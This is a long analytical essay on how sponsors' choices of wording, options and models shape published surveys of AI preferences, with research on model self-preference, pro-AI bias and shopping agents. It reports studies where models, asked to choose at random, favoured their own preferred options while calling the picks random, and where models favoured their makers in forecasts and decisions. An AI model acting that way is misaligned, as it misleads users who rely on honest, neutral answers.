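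Sample sizes can also mislead. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* draws on 792 conversations, but they cover 33 product categories and two AI systems, which leaves 12 for each system in each category. According to SparkToro, Gumshoe advises that ten prompts in seven phrasings on seven models give 490 answers and a margin of error of about 5 points, and that 20 such passes reduce it to 1 point. Those are roughly the margins for independent answers. If answers to the same prompt were as strongly correlated as Żatuchin's (0.258), the 490 answers would give only as much information as about 37 independent ones, with a margin of about 16 points, and 20 passes would raise that number only to about 39. A marketer who can pay for more runs would do better to add prompts than to repeat the same ones.

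Gumshoe sells the kind of visibility percentage that the study endorsed, and Fishkin was open about the partnership. He said that SparkToro had no stake in the result, although in the same talk he presented a new SparkToro feature that suggests prompts for such tracking. The arithmetic supports the main conclusion whoever benefits from it. The share of answers that name a brand is usable if it covers one assistant, one kind of purchase and many differently worded prompts, and if the seller reports a margin of error based on the number of prompts. A brand that appears in 97% of such answers is clearly better placed than one that appears in 40%. A screenshot, a position in one list or a three-point rise since last month is not worth paying for.

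Even a carefully measured percentage may not describe the answers customers see, because researchers usually query models through a programming interface. Search Engine Land lists as an open question whether the interface gives the same answers that ordinary users get. Żatuchin discovered partway through data collection that 600 calls to OpenAI's model had run without the web search that the study required, and had to repeat all of them.

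## How a sponsor's choices select the result

A published survey of language models reflects one set of choices about wording, options, order, role, models and coding. The sponsor usually makes all of these choices and can see the answers before deciding what to publish. Each choice may change the result only a little, but a sponsor who makes them all while looking at the answers can change it a lot.

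Combining Wu's eight framings with three roles for the model (none, a saver or an autonomous agent) and two formats (with and without a neutral option) would make 48 surveys. Without collecting new answers, a sponsor could then count stablecoins as crypto or as dollars and weight the models in any of four ways, making 384 possible results.

Pollsters could also try several versions of a survey, but they would need another sample of people for each one. New versions of a model survey are very cheap. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, Wu's test of eight framings would cost $7.20 and the Bitcoin Policy Institute's 9,072 answers about $91. A sponsor can try dozens of versions in an afternoon and publish only one.

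### One set of answers, several headlines

The rankings Wu collected show how much a sponsor's choices can change the result. The headlines below are invented, but each is accurate about how often the same nine models ranked Bitcoin in their top three.

| Possible sponsor | Framing | Bitcoin in the top three | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin advocacy group | Autonomous economic agent | 100% | "AI models unanimous: Bitcoin is top-three money" |
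| Crypto broker | Investment return | 77.3% | "Three in four AI rankings name Bitcoin a top investment" |
| Newspaper | Average of all eight | 54% | "AI is split on Bitcoin" |
| Banking lobby | Reserve asset | 2.2% | "Just 1 AI ranking in 45 backs Bitcoin as a reserve" |

The average depends on which framings Wu included, even though it looks like the fairest of the four. Without the crisis and agent framings, it falls to 39%, close to the 37.5% that random rankings would produce. Adding a second crisis framing with a similar result would raise the average.

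A sponsor can also choose the measure after collecting the answers. When Wu asked about a medium of exchange, models put Bitcoin in the top three in 58% of rankings and above the Treasury bill in 90%. A Bitcoin company would prefer the second figure, although Treasury bills are poorly suited to everyday payments.

The same choice arises in tests of accuracy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and reported that 90% of their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed without one. Someone who saw only the 90% figure would be unlikely to guess this.

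### Selection without dishonesty

A sponsor's choices can select the result even if nobody lies or hides anything. Suppose a team runs a small pilot and gets noncommittal answers, so it adds an instruction to choose. Some answers then object that a model has no bank account, so the team adds an instruction to act as an economic agent. When the answers look sensible, the team stops changing the prompt and runs the full survey. Each change solves a real problem, but the answers probably look sensible because they are close to what the team expected. Teams seldom investigate a welcome answer the way they would a surprising one.

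Researchers can make a series of reasonable decisions and run only one final analysis, yet reach a result they would not have reached if the data had come out differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

Several small decisions can add up to a large shift in the result. Suppose a model is exactly undecided between Bitcoin and dollars, and a team faces five decisions with two defensible options each. One option shifts the logit by 0.4 towards Bitcoin and the other by 0.4 towards dollars, so a single decision moves the probability of choosing Bitcoin from 50% to 60% or 40%. Of the 32 possible combinations, 20 give 40% or 60%, ten give 23% or 77%, one gives 12% and one gives 88%. A team that chose at random would get 88% only one time in 32, but a team that always chose the option that favoured Bitcoin would get it every time, and no single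 decision would look suspicious.

In a 2025 paper, Thomas Kosch and Sebastian Feger called this problem prompt-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. The largest test so far, *Large Language Model Hacking*, also from 2025, studied models that label texts for social scientists. Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about one conclusion in three was wrong. A few models and a handful of reworded prompts were enough to make almost anything look statistically significant.

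Readers would find it harder to spot a selected result in a survey of a model's preferences than in a labelling task. They can check a model's labels against human labels, but they have no such reference for which money it prefers.

There is no evidence that the Bitcoin Policy Institute tried other prompts and discarded them. It didn't need to do that to influence the result, since an organisation that thinks about money in terms of censorship resistance and counterparty risk would probably mention both in its first draft of the prompts.

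### Sponsorship in medicine and polling

The best evidence on how sponsors affect results comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have them.

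Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and better on blinding, so poor technique doesn't explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are decisions that those checks don't cover, including what to compare the drug with. A manufacturer can run an excellent trial that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. The list of options can affect the result of a survey of models in the same way. Bitcoin, for example, did well for payments when stablecoins were not among the options.

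The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's claim that more capable models prefer Bitcoin has the same weakness, because the results for individual models on its website contradict it.

American election polls are a second comparison. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, has estimated that the polls campaigns release overstate their own candidate's margin by roughly five points. Most of this could come from selection, since campaigns poll repeatedly for their own use and have good reason to keep bad results private. Polls on issues and surveys of models are harder to judge because no election follows to show whether they were right.

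These figures don't apply directly to language models. Medical trials take years, and many countries require researchers to register them in advance. Surveys of models are quick and don't have to be registered, so sponsors have more freedom to shape the result, but outsiders can also repeat them far more cheaply than a trial.

### The Missouri letters

On 23 June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst, "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Three days later, it published the results in a blog post that criticised the chatbots. That summer, this single question led to official demands for companies' internal records.

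| Chatbot | Where it placed Donald Trump |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Last |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Last |
| Meta AI | Last |
| xAI's Grok | First |
| DeepSeek | First |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Declined to rank |

The question doesn't define what makes a president good or bad "in regards to antisemitism". The criterion could be his own remarks, his policies towards Israel, his treatment of American Jews or the number of attacks during his term. The chatbots interpreted it differently. Grok and DeepSeek cited the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. ChatGPT cited Trump's response to far-right violence. Meta AI put Joe Biden first, although it reported that its search had found no direct information about his position.

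The chatbots also worked from different material, since four could search the web but the researchers did not use DeepSeek's search function. The post doesn't mention any repeated runs. Five rankings are also too few to support a general claim about chatbots. If each chatbot had picked its last-place president at random, the same president would have come last in at least three of the five lists 29% of the time.

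The blog post reported all six responses, but the Media Research Center's social media announcement, which the Washington Examiner reproduced, named only the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last. The announcement called the result a "NEW STUDY" and said the three had called him "the most anti-Semitic" of the five, which is a stronger charge than the ranking. It would have been just as accurate to report that the chatbots that answered split three to two over Trump.

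Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, relied on the post when he sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, dated 9 July, Bailey (2025) cites the post in a footnote and states that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump last. In fact, Copilot was the one chatbot that had declined to give a ranking. Bailey asks whether Microsoft designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. He also demands documents on how the company restricts the material its chatbot uses, and all records explaining why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavourably.

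Bailey's legal basis was Missouri's consumer protection law. In his press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he suggested that companies might be deceiving customers by advertising their chatbots as neutral. The release correctly names the three chatbots that ranked Trump last, but it still lists Copilot among those that gave "deeply misleading answers". It calls the request for a ranking "a straightforward historical question".

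Two legal scholars interviewed for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that a state can't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's products talk about a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford pointed out that letters making such threats can succeed without a court case, because they may bring out embarrassing internal emails and companies may prefer to appease officials. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply.

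The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism* reports that when a reporter asked ChatGPT the question again, it mentioned Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes and his use of the slur "shylock". There may have been reasons for ChatGPT's ranking, good or bad, and Bailey's list of pro-Israel policies addressed a somewhat different question.

None of the four companies seems to have published a reply, and no lawsuit over the rankings is publicly known. Bailey left office two months later to become co-deputy director of the FBI (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Announces Catherine L. Hanaway as Missouri’s Next Attorney General*, 2025).

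MRC Free Speech America has continued to run short tests of this kind, with different questions and groups of chatbots. In July 2025 it asked seven chatbots, now including Claude, to say in one word whether various leaders were good, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*. In October it asked five, without Claude or DeepSeek, "Who is responsible for the peace deal between Israel and Hamas?" It may have had practical reasons for changing the group, but with so few chatbots, adding or dropping one can change the majority answer.

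### Surveys by think tanks and advocacy groups

Sponsors of larger surveys face similar choices. In 2025 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, asked five models to rate 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria, such as objectivity and moral integrity. AEI was one of the 26, as MRC Free Speech America noted in its report on the results, so it had a direct stake in the ratings. Its summary, *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality* (2025), gives average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for the centre-left, 3.4 for both the left and the centre-right, and 2.8 for the right.

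Those four averages allow several comparisons:

| Comparison | Gap in favour of the first group |
|---|---|
| Centre-left and right | 1.1 |
| Left and right | 0.6 |
| Centre-left and centre-right | 0.5 |
| Left and centre-right | 0 |

AEI put the largest gap in its key findings. It also singled out three criteria, on which the gap between the centre-left and the right averaged 1.3 points. The gap on the other nine must have averaged about 1.0. AEI reported the tie between the left and the centre-right, but MRC Free Speech America then wrote that the chatbots had "favored leftist think tanks".

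The choice of comparison can't explain the whole finding, because right-leaning think tanks came last in every version that AEI describes. But their low ratings don't necessarily show bias, since an unbiased judge would also rate think tanks differently if some published better research than others. AEI takes the similarity of the five models' ratings as evidence that the bias lies in the models' underlying behaviour rather than in any one company's decisions. That similarity could equally come from the think tanks' reputations in the text that all five models learned from.

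The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, surveyed four models for its report *Generating Hate*. It asked them how far they agreed with statements in six categories related to antisemitism and bias against Israel, and collected 8,600 answers from each. Its research partner, Builders for Tomorrow, funds work against "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies". Agreement scales suit this purpose because they let a researcher compare answers to many statements, but the answers are also subject to the yes–no biases that models show on other subjects. Readers can't tell much about the survey's precision from the total of 34,400 answers without knowing how many different statements it used.

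This survey, too, gained official recognition when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included it in its database of harm caused by AI. The entry, *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025), classes the findings as an incident in which harm was "realized and ongoing". The ADL had measured how models respond to researchers' statements, which may be good evidence of a risk but doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

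The ADL later tested how well six models detect antisemitism and other extremism. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* lists overall scores of 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. ChatGPT came second, although GPT had the lowest scores in the earlier survey's categories on Israel and on its war with Hamas. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests measured different things, but OpenAI could cite the later test and its critics could cite the earlier one.

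A sponsor can select answers on economic policy just as easily. Opper, an AI software company, publishes debates in which several models vote on a question. In one debate, Gemini 3.1 Pro was able to vote for a specific kind of tax and chose one on the value of land. In another, about replacing other major taxes across the United States with a land value tax, it voted no after reading GPT-5.4's argument. These positions are compatible, since a person can think a tax is the best available and still not want it to replace the others. But a campaign for the tax could cite the first vote as an endorsement, and its opponents could cite the second as a rejection.

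Some sponsors select from other people's surveys instead of running their own. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) summarises several academic studies. It reports that attempts to draw antisemitic content from six models succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, "averaging 75.7%" across eight categories of bias. That average is not the average of the range, which covers antisemitism alone. The mean of the six antisemitism rates in the institute's chart is 51%. The report also describes these as tests of "today's leading AI chatbots", though the study dates from 2024 and some of the models are older. It does warn that what users can trick a model into writing differs from how the model normally behaves.

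### A public relations firm's brand survey

Marketing firms usually publish rankings of brands. In 2026 the public relations firm 5W tested how five AI services describe 25 AI companies, using 32,200 prompts in two rounds. The main finding, as presented in Everything-PR's *Every Major AI Assistant Favors Its Parent Company* (2026), is that AI assistants tend to recommend their own makers, with Claude as the only exception.

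| Service | How often it recommended its own maker, compared with the other services |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (questions about search tools only) | 2.4 times |
| ChatGPT | 2.0 times |
| Gemini | 1.7 times |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.6 times |
| Claude | 1.2 times |

By this measure, Claude also favoured its maker, but less than the others did. 5W allows a tolerance of 0.4 for these figures, so Claude's result is consistent with no favouritism, but the gap between Claude and Google AI Overviews is also no larger than that tolerance. The headline "All five services recommend their makers more than rivals do, by varying amounts" would fit the figures better, though it is less striking.

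The choice of questions also affects the result. Anthropic received 14.8% of all citations but 31.2% on questions about AI safety and responsible use, so its marketing department and a competitor's could each take a true figure that suited them from the same survey.

5W published only findings that stayed within 2 percentage points between the two rounds. This is a useful precaution against random variation, and more than many marketing surveys take, but it wouldn't remove wording effects if both rounds used the same wording. The firm also has something to sell. Everything-PR's article advises AI companies to treat their code pages and release notes as part of their brand, which is the kind of work a communications firm does for clients.

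### When AI companies test for neutrality

AI companies also run such tests on their own models. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. For example, one pair asked for an essay praising the Democrats' approach to health care and another praising the Republicans'. A Claude model judged whether the two responses to each pair showed the same effort and quality.

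On this measure of even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic also measured how often a response acknowledged the other side's arguments, and Opus 4.1 came first with 46%. Anthropic reported both measures and published the prompts, but a company that wanted to rank first could have reported only the second.

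Anthropic still chose to define neutrality as equal treatment of two requests. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and yet favour one when a user asks which has the better policy. Using Claude as the judge is another possible source of bias, although Anthropic also tried a competitor's model as the judge.

A company can have a semi-independent body run the survey. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, asked ten models from Meta and its competitors seven questions about political criticism. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models were less willing to criticise the authorities in countries that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, than in countries such as Britain and Japan. Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not one against Thailand's king.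 The Board said it could not determine the cause. It asked only in English, and the size of the effect may depend on the language, since a separate academic study found that ChatGPT described China's political system differently in Chinese.

### The case for sponsored surveys

A sponsor can have a stake in a finding and still be right. AEI's result points in the same direction as research by people with nothing to gain from it, including Törnberg and Schimmel's test, where models given no information about the user mostly gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Interested parties also ask questions that nobody else would pay to investigate. Before the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its survey, academics had shown little interest in what money AI agents would choose.

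When sponsors publish their methods, other people can find their mistakes. Anyone who opened the blog post in Bailey's footnote could see that Copilot had not ranked Trump at all. The Washington Post went further and released the full code for its 2026 test of chatbots' politics, as The Decoder notes.

Researchers without a stake make the same design errors. Wu left stablecoins off the list. The Post sorted answers into left and right, which The Decoder considers too simple for subjects where one side's position conflicts with the scientific consensus. Academics also have incentives, since journal editors are more likely to want a paper that reports a striking bias than one that reports none.

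These are reasons to judge a survey by its design, but the sponsor still matters. A sponsor's errors tend to favor one side, whereas errors by disinterested researchers should fall on both. Checking a survey also takes longer than publicizing it. Bailey's letter to Microsoft came 13 days after the blog post, and Wu's audit appeared about two months after the Bitcoin Policy Institute's headline.

### What disclosure rules require

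Pollsters have long dealt with sponsors by requiring disclosure. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists what members must publish with any result. Most of these requirements also apply to surveys of language models, but such surveys need additional ones.

| What AAPOR's code requires | What a survey of models would need to add |
|---|---|
| Who sponsored and conducted the research, and where the money came from | Whether the sponsor sells, owns or campaigns for any of the options |
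| Exact wording of the questions, with any earlier text that could influence answers | The system prompt, the order of the options and whether each question began a new chat |
| The population and how the researchers chose the sample | Exact model versions, the reason for including each and the weight it received |
| Dates and method of data collection | Temperature, language, web search, and whether the answers came from the public app or a programming interface |
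| Sample size and precision | The number of different prompts, as well as the total number of answers |
| Weighting and processing of the data | The judge model's instructions, any human checks and the number of refusals |

MRC Free Speech America's post does fairly well by some of these standards, since it gives the date, the exact prompt and the use of web search. But it names only products such as "ChatGPT", which can run on several models. The Bitcoin Policy Institute disclosed more than any other sponsor described here, including its system prompt and the judge's instructions.

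A funding disclosure can be technically complete and still easy to miss. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy describes its work as data-driven research that takes no policy positions. Only a notice at the foot of the page, after the conclusion, states that an American firm distributes the material for a German media agency, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The page is in a public Justice Department file because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register such material.

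AAPOR's list has a more serious gap for surveys of models. It requires pollsters to disclose the questions behind the results they report, but not the versions they tried and abandoned. Pollsters try few versions on people because each new sample is expensive, but models are cheaper to survey again. A survey of models should therefore state how many prompts, roles and groups of models the researchers tried before the final version, and what those earlier versions showed. Outsiders can't fully verify such a statement, but they can run a few obvious alternatives themselves, and they have more reason to do so when a sponsor reports having tried only one prompt.

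## Preferences that hold up, and whether models act on them

Wording, roles and sponsors' choices can greatly affect a survey's result, but some leanings persist when researchers change the question. The best-tested ones concern the models themselves, AI as a field, and company shares.

### Models' preference for themselves

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic test, a model read a list of very positive and very negative words, such as "love" and "war", and wrote one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Claude". A model that always matched its own name with the good words and its rival's with the bad ones would score 100%, and a model with no preference would score about 50%. When tested on their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4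 scored between 87% and 98% against each rival.

The effect vanished when the researchers tested GPT-4o through its programming interface. They suspected the model could no longer identify itself, because the website adds a system prompt that identifies it as ChatGPT and the interface does not. When they asked GPT-4o through the interface which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. They then added one line to the system prompt, giving the model either its true identity or its rival's.

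| Identity in the system prompt | GPT-4o: own name over Gemini | GPT-4o: own name over Claude | Gemini 2.0 Flash: own name over GPT | Gemini 2.0 Flash: own name over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Its own | 94% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| The rival's | Under 1% | Under 1% | 56% | 12% |

Models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) also favoured themselves when told their true identity, and being told a false one weakened or reversed the preference. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's scores unchanged and lowered GPT-4o's only slightly. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not make GPT-4o favour GPT, so the appearance of the name alone can't explain the result. The models also favoured "Kingo", a chatbot the researchers had made up, when the prompt said they were Kingo.

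Lehr and colleagues argue that this is not role-play, because a model playing a part should have become neutral when asked to be. That argument is weak, since the prompt still said "You are ChatGPT", and a model could play a ChatGPT that tries to be fair and fails. Their better evidence comes from a version that had no system prompt and replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them". Both models still matched "me" with the good words. This suggests a general link between "self" and "good", which the prompt then attaches to a name. The link may come from human writing, since people tend to describe themselves favourably.

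Models therefore consistently prefer whatever identity the prompt gives them. A headline such as "GPT-4o prefers OpenAI's products" would be true of the model on the website but not through the API.

The models' assigned identity had a consistent but small effect on their decisions. GPT-4o, under its own identity, rated a job candidate who had praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and an otherwise similar candidate who had praised Gemini at 4.98. In 20 of 24 such tests on job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity.

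### AI as a recommendation

Models also tend to recommend AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. None of the 20 questions, each asked in five paraphrases, mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average position in those was 1.2. Nearly every list about study and start-ups included it, compared with 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. No single model produced the result, since the overall share ranged from 57% to 86% across models.

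The researchers call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often good advice should mention AI. To test whether models overrate AI, they compared models' salary estimates with official records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs in American government files with 1,002 other jobs that had the same occupation code, state, industry and wage level. Models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. For 495 of the pairs, the researchers also swapped the job titles and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, whereas the recorded wages for AI jobs were only 2.7% higher.

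The title clearly affects the estimate, but the estimate may be more accurate than it looks. The files record the "prevailing wage", an official rate for an occupation and area that employers of certain foreign workers must at least match. Two jobs with the same occupation, state and wage level will usually have similar prevailing wages, even if one employer pays extra for AI skills. So some of the apparent bias could be real knowledge about pay that the files don't capture.

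Another experiment avoids this problem by having models estimate how many degrees and other credentials particular programmes had awarded, given the previous year's number. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. The comparison with those subjects also makes general enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation.

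### Leanings in investment analysis

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used balanced evidence to test whether models lean towards buying or selling particular companies' shares. Six models read equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and for selling shares in each of 427 S&P 500 companies. Every argument predicted a 5% change in price. The models had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the arguments in a new random order each time.

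The score for each company is the difference between the numbers of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten and with any minus sign removed:

score = |buy − sell| / 10

Ten identical answers score 1 and an even split scores 0. A model that answered at random would average about 0.25, because ten random answers seldom split exactly evenly.

DeepSeek V3's answers agreed with its majority verdict 93% of the time for the largest quarter of the companies (an average score of 0.86) and 84% of the time for the smallest (0.67). The gap between size groups was statistically significant in four of the six models. GPT-4.1 showed hardly any gap, averaging 0.43 for the largest companies and 0.40 for the smallest.

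Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, but the score can't establish that because it counts ten "sell" answers the same as ten "buy" answers. DeepSeek V3 may have had firmer views about well-known companies, favourable or not. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, a follow-up on five open-weight models, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a score that distinguishes "buy" from "sell". They found that Llama 4 Scout, one of the most consistent models in the earlier study, leaned towards buying overall. Most of its firm verdicts were therefore probably "buy", but a general lean towards buying doesn't show a preference for large companies.

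The evidence on sectors is weaker. Llama 4 Scout was most consistent about energy companies, DeepSeek V3 about technology and Qwen3 235B about utilities. Lee and colleagues compared each model's highest-scoring sector with its lowest and found a significant gap in four models. But 11 sectors make 55 possible pairs, and choosing the most extreme pair after seeing the scores makes a significant gap much more likely to appear by chance.

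The test of investment styles compared arguments that recent price trends would continue with arguments that they would reverse. Each style supported "buy" and "sell" equally often, so a general preference for "buy" could not affect the result. All six models chose the reversal side more often, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Most models also kept to their preferred style in more than 40% of answers when the forecast price change was 15% in the opposing arguments and only 5% in the supporting ones.

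### Why these findings hold up better

The strongest of these experiments measure how much a model's answers change when one detail of the prompt changes. Trabelsi and colleagues changed only a job title, and Lehr and colleagues changed only the model's identity. If the rest of the wording raises both results by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. The Bitcoin Policy Institute reported how often models chose Bitcoin under one prompt, so its figure includes any effect of that prompt's wording. Wu swapped the attributes of Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, a test that has the same advantage as the job-title test and produced one of the clearer results about Bitcoin.

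The researchers also used more separate items, with 495 pairs in the job-title test and 427 companies in the share test, compared with the Institute's 28 scenarios, so a single odd question had less influence on the results. The salary bias appeared in all 11 models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one developer's models.

Even with these designs, the results depend partly on the prompt. A model can show a preference for its own name only if the prompt supplies the name, and the list of AI recommendations might look different in a few years when training text has changed. But the claims are narrow enough to hold despite those changes, because they include the conditions that trigger the preference.

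### Stated and revealed preferences

The Bitcoin survey measured what economists call stated preferences, although the Institute called them "revealed". A model that answered "Bitcoin" didn't have to give up dollars or pay a fee, and it could choose again in the next run.

Gilliam made this objection in the Blockworks newsletter and added that agents making real payments will face obstacles such as identity checks, fraud and the need to keep access keys safe. They may then make practical choices that differ from their survey answers.

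The Institute could reply that it meant "revealed" in the looser sense that some computer scientists use. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), for example, treats a model's pick of a nappy brand as a revealed preference and the model's estimate of how likely it is to pick each brand as a stated one, although neither involves a purchase. The technical distinction is legitimate, but a policymaker who reads that AI agents have "revealed" a preference for Bitcoin will reasonably assume that some agents have used Bitcoin.

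Gu and colleagues, who also use the word for choices in imagined situations, asked models 23 general questions in ten paraphrases each, and then put the same principles into short scenarios with two options. Their measure of the gap is the change in the probability that a model follows a principle P:

gap = |Pr(P in the scenarios) − Pr(P in the general question)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in four of ten scenarios, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap averaged about 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and almost the same for GPT-4.1, but the two models were inconsistent about different things. On questions about returning favours and trust, GPT-4.1's gap averaged 62 points and Gemini's 29. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's gap was the maximum 100 points.

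Some of these pairs compare different questions. In one, the general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the scenario has the model play Peter, who earns $80,000, and say which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still give Peter different tastes without contradicting itself. The results are good evidence that a model's answer about a principle may not predict its answer about a case, but they don't show what a model does when its choice has effects.

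Economists also have formal tests of whether a set of choices could come from someone consistently pursuing one goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends such tests for checking a trained model but warns that the results depend on the prompt, the subject and the model version. Passing such a test therefore doesn't establish that the model has stable preferences.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

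A person who badly wants a prize will usually try harder to win it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The rankings predicted 94% of held-back choices, so they were far from random.

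The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the researchers paired an entry written for an outcome the model had ranked high with one written for an outcome it had ranked low. Three judge models chose the better entry without seeing the promise. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

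| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with the change |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make an effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The result for harmful outcomes indicates that the models didn't ignore the promise. They may have learned in post-training to avoid helping with harm without learning to work harder for causes they rank highly.

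Preferences can still predict other choices. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' refusals and donation advice followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers to standard one-off questions implied more concern for the other player's earnings and for the environment than their moves in strategic games did. A survey of those answers would have overstated the models' generosity in the games.

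Sometimes a preference affects an answer that is supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate sessions, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the picks as random. The bias remained when the researchers gave the models a clock reading they could have used to choose randomly.

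The same researchers tested whether models favour their makers in forecasts. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The GPT result is hard to predict from the word-association test, in which GPT-4o matched the good words with OpenAI rather than Google 98% of the time when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. The two tests used different GPT models, but a strong association clearly doesn't have to produce a biased forecast. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

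In an exploratory experiment, they also found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer to a recipient the models favoured. That seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. One possible reason is that completing a transfer directly produces the preferred outcome, whereas writing a better essay only makes an imaginary sponsor more likely to pay.

### What shopping agents choose

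Shopping experiments come closer to measuring what models do, because the model has to select a product for someone. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of eight products to put in the basket. The researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

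All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible buyer would. They also responded to features that say little or nothing about quality:

| Change to a product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" label | 10% to 24% | 10% to 20% | 10% to 43% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 10% to 9% | 10% to 8% | 10% to 8% |
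| Rating rises by 0.1 | 10% to 15% | 10% to 20% | 10% to 16% |

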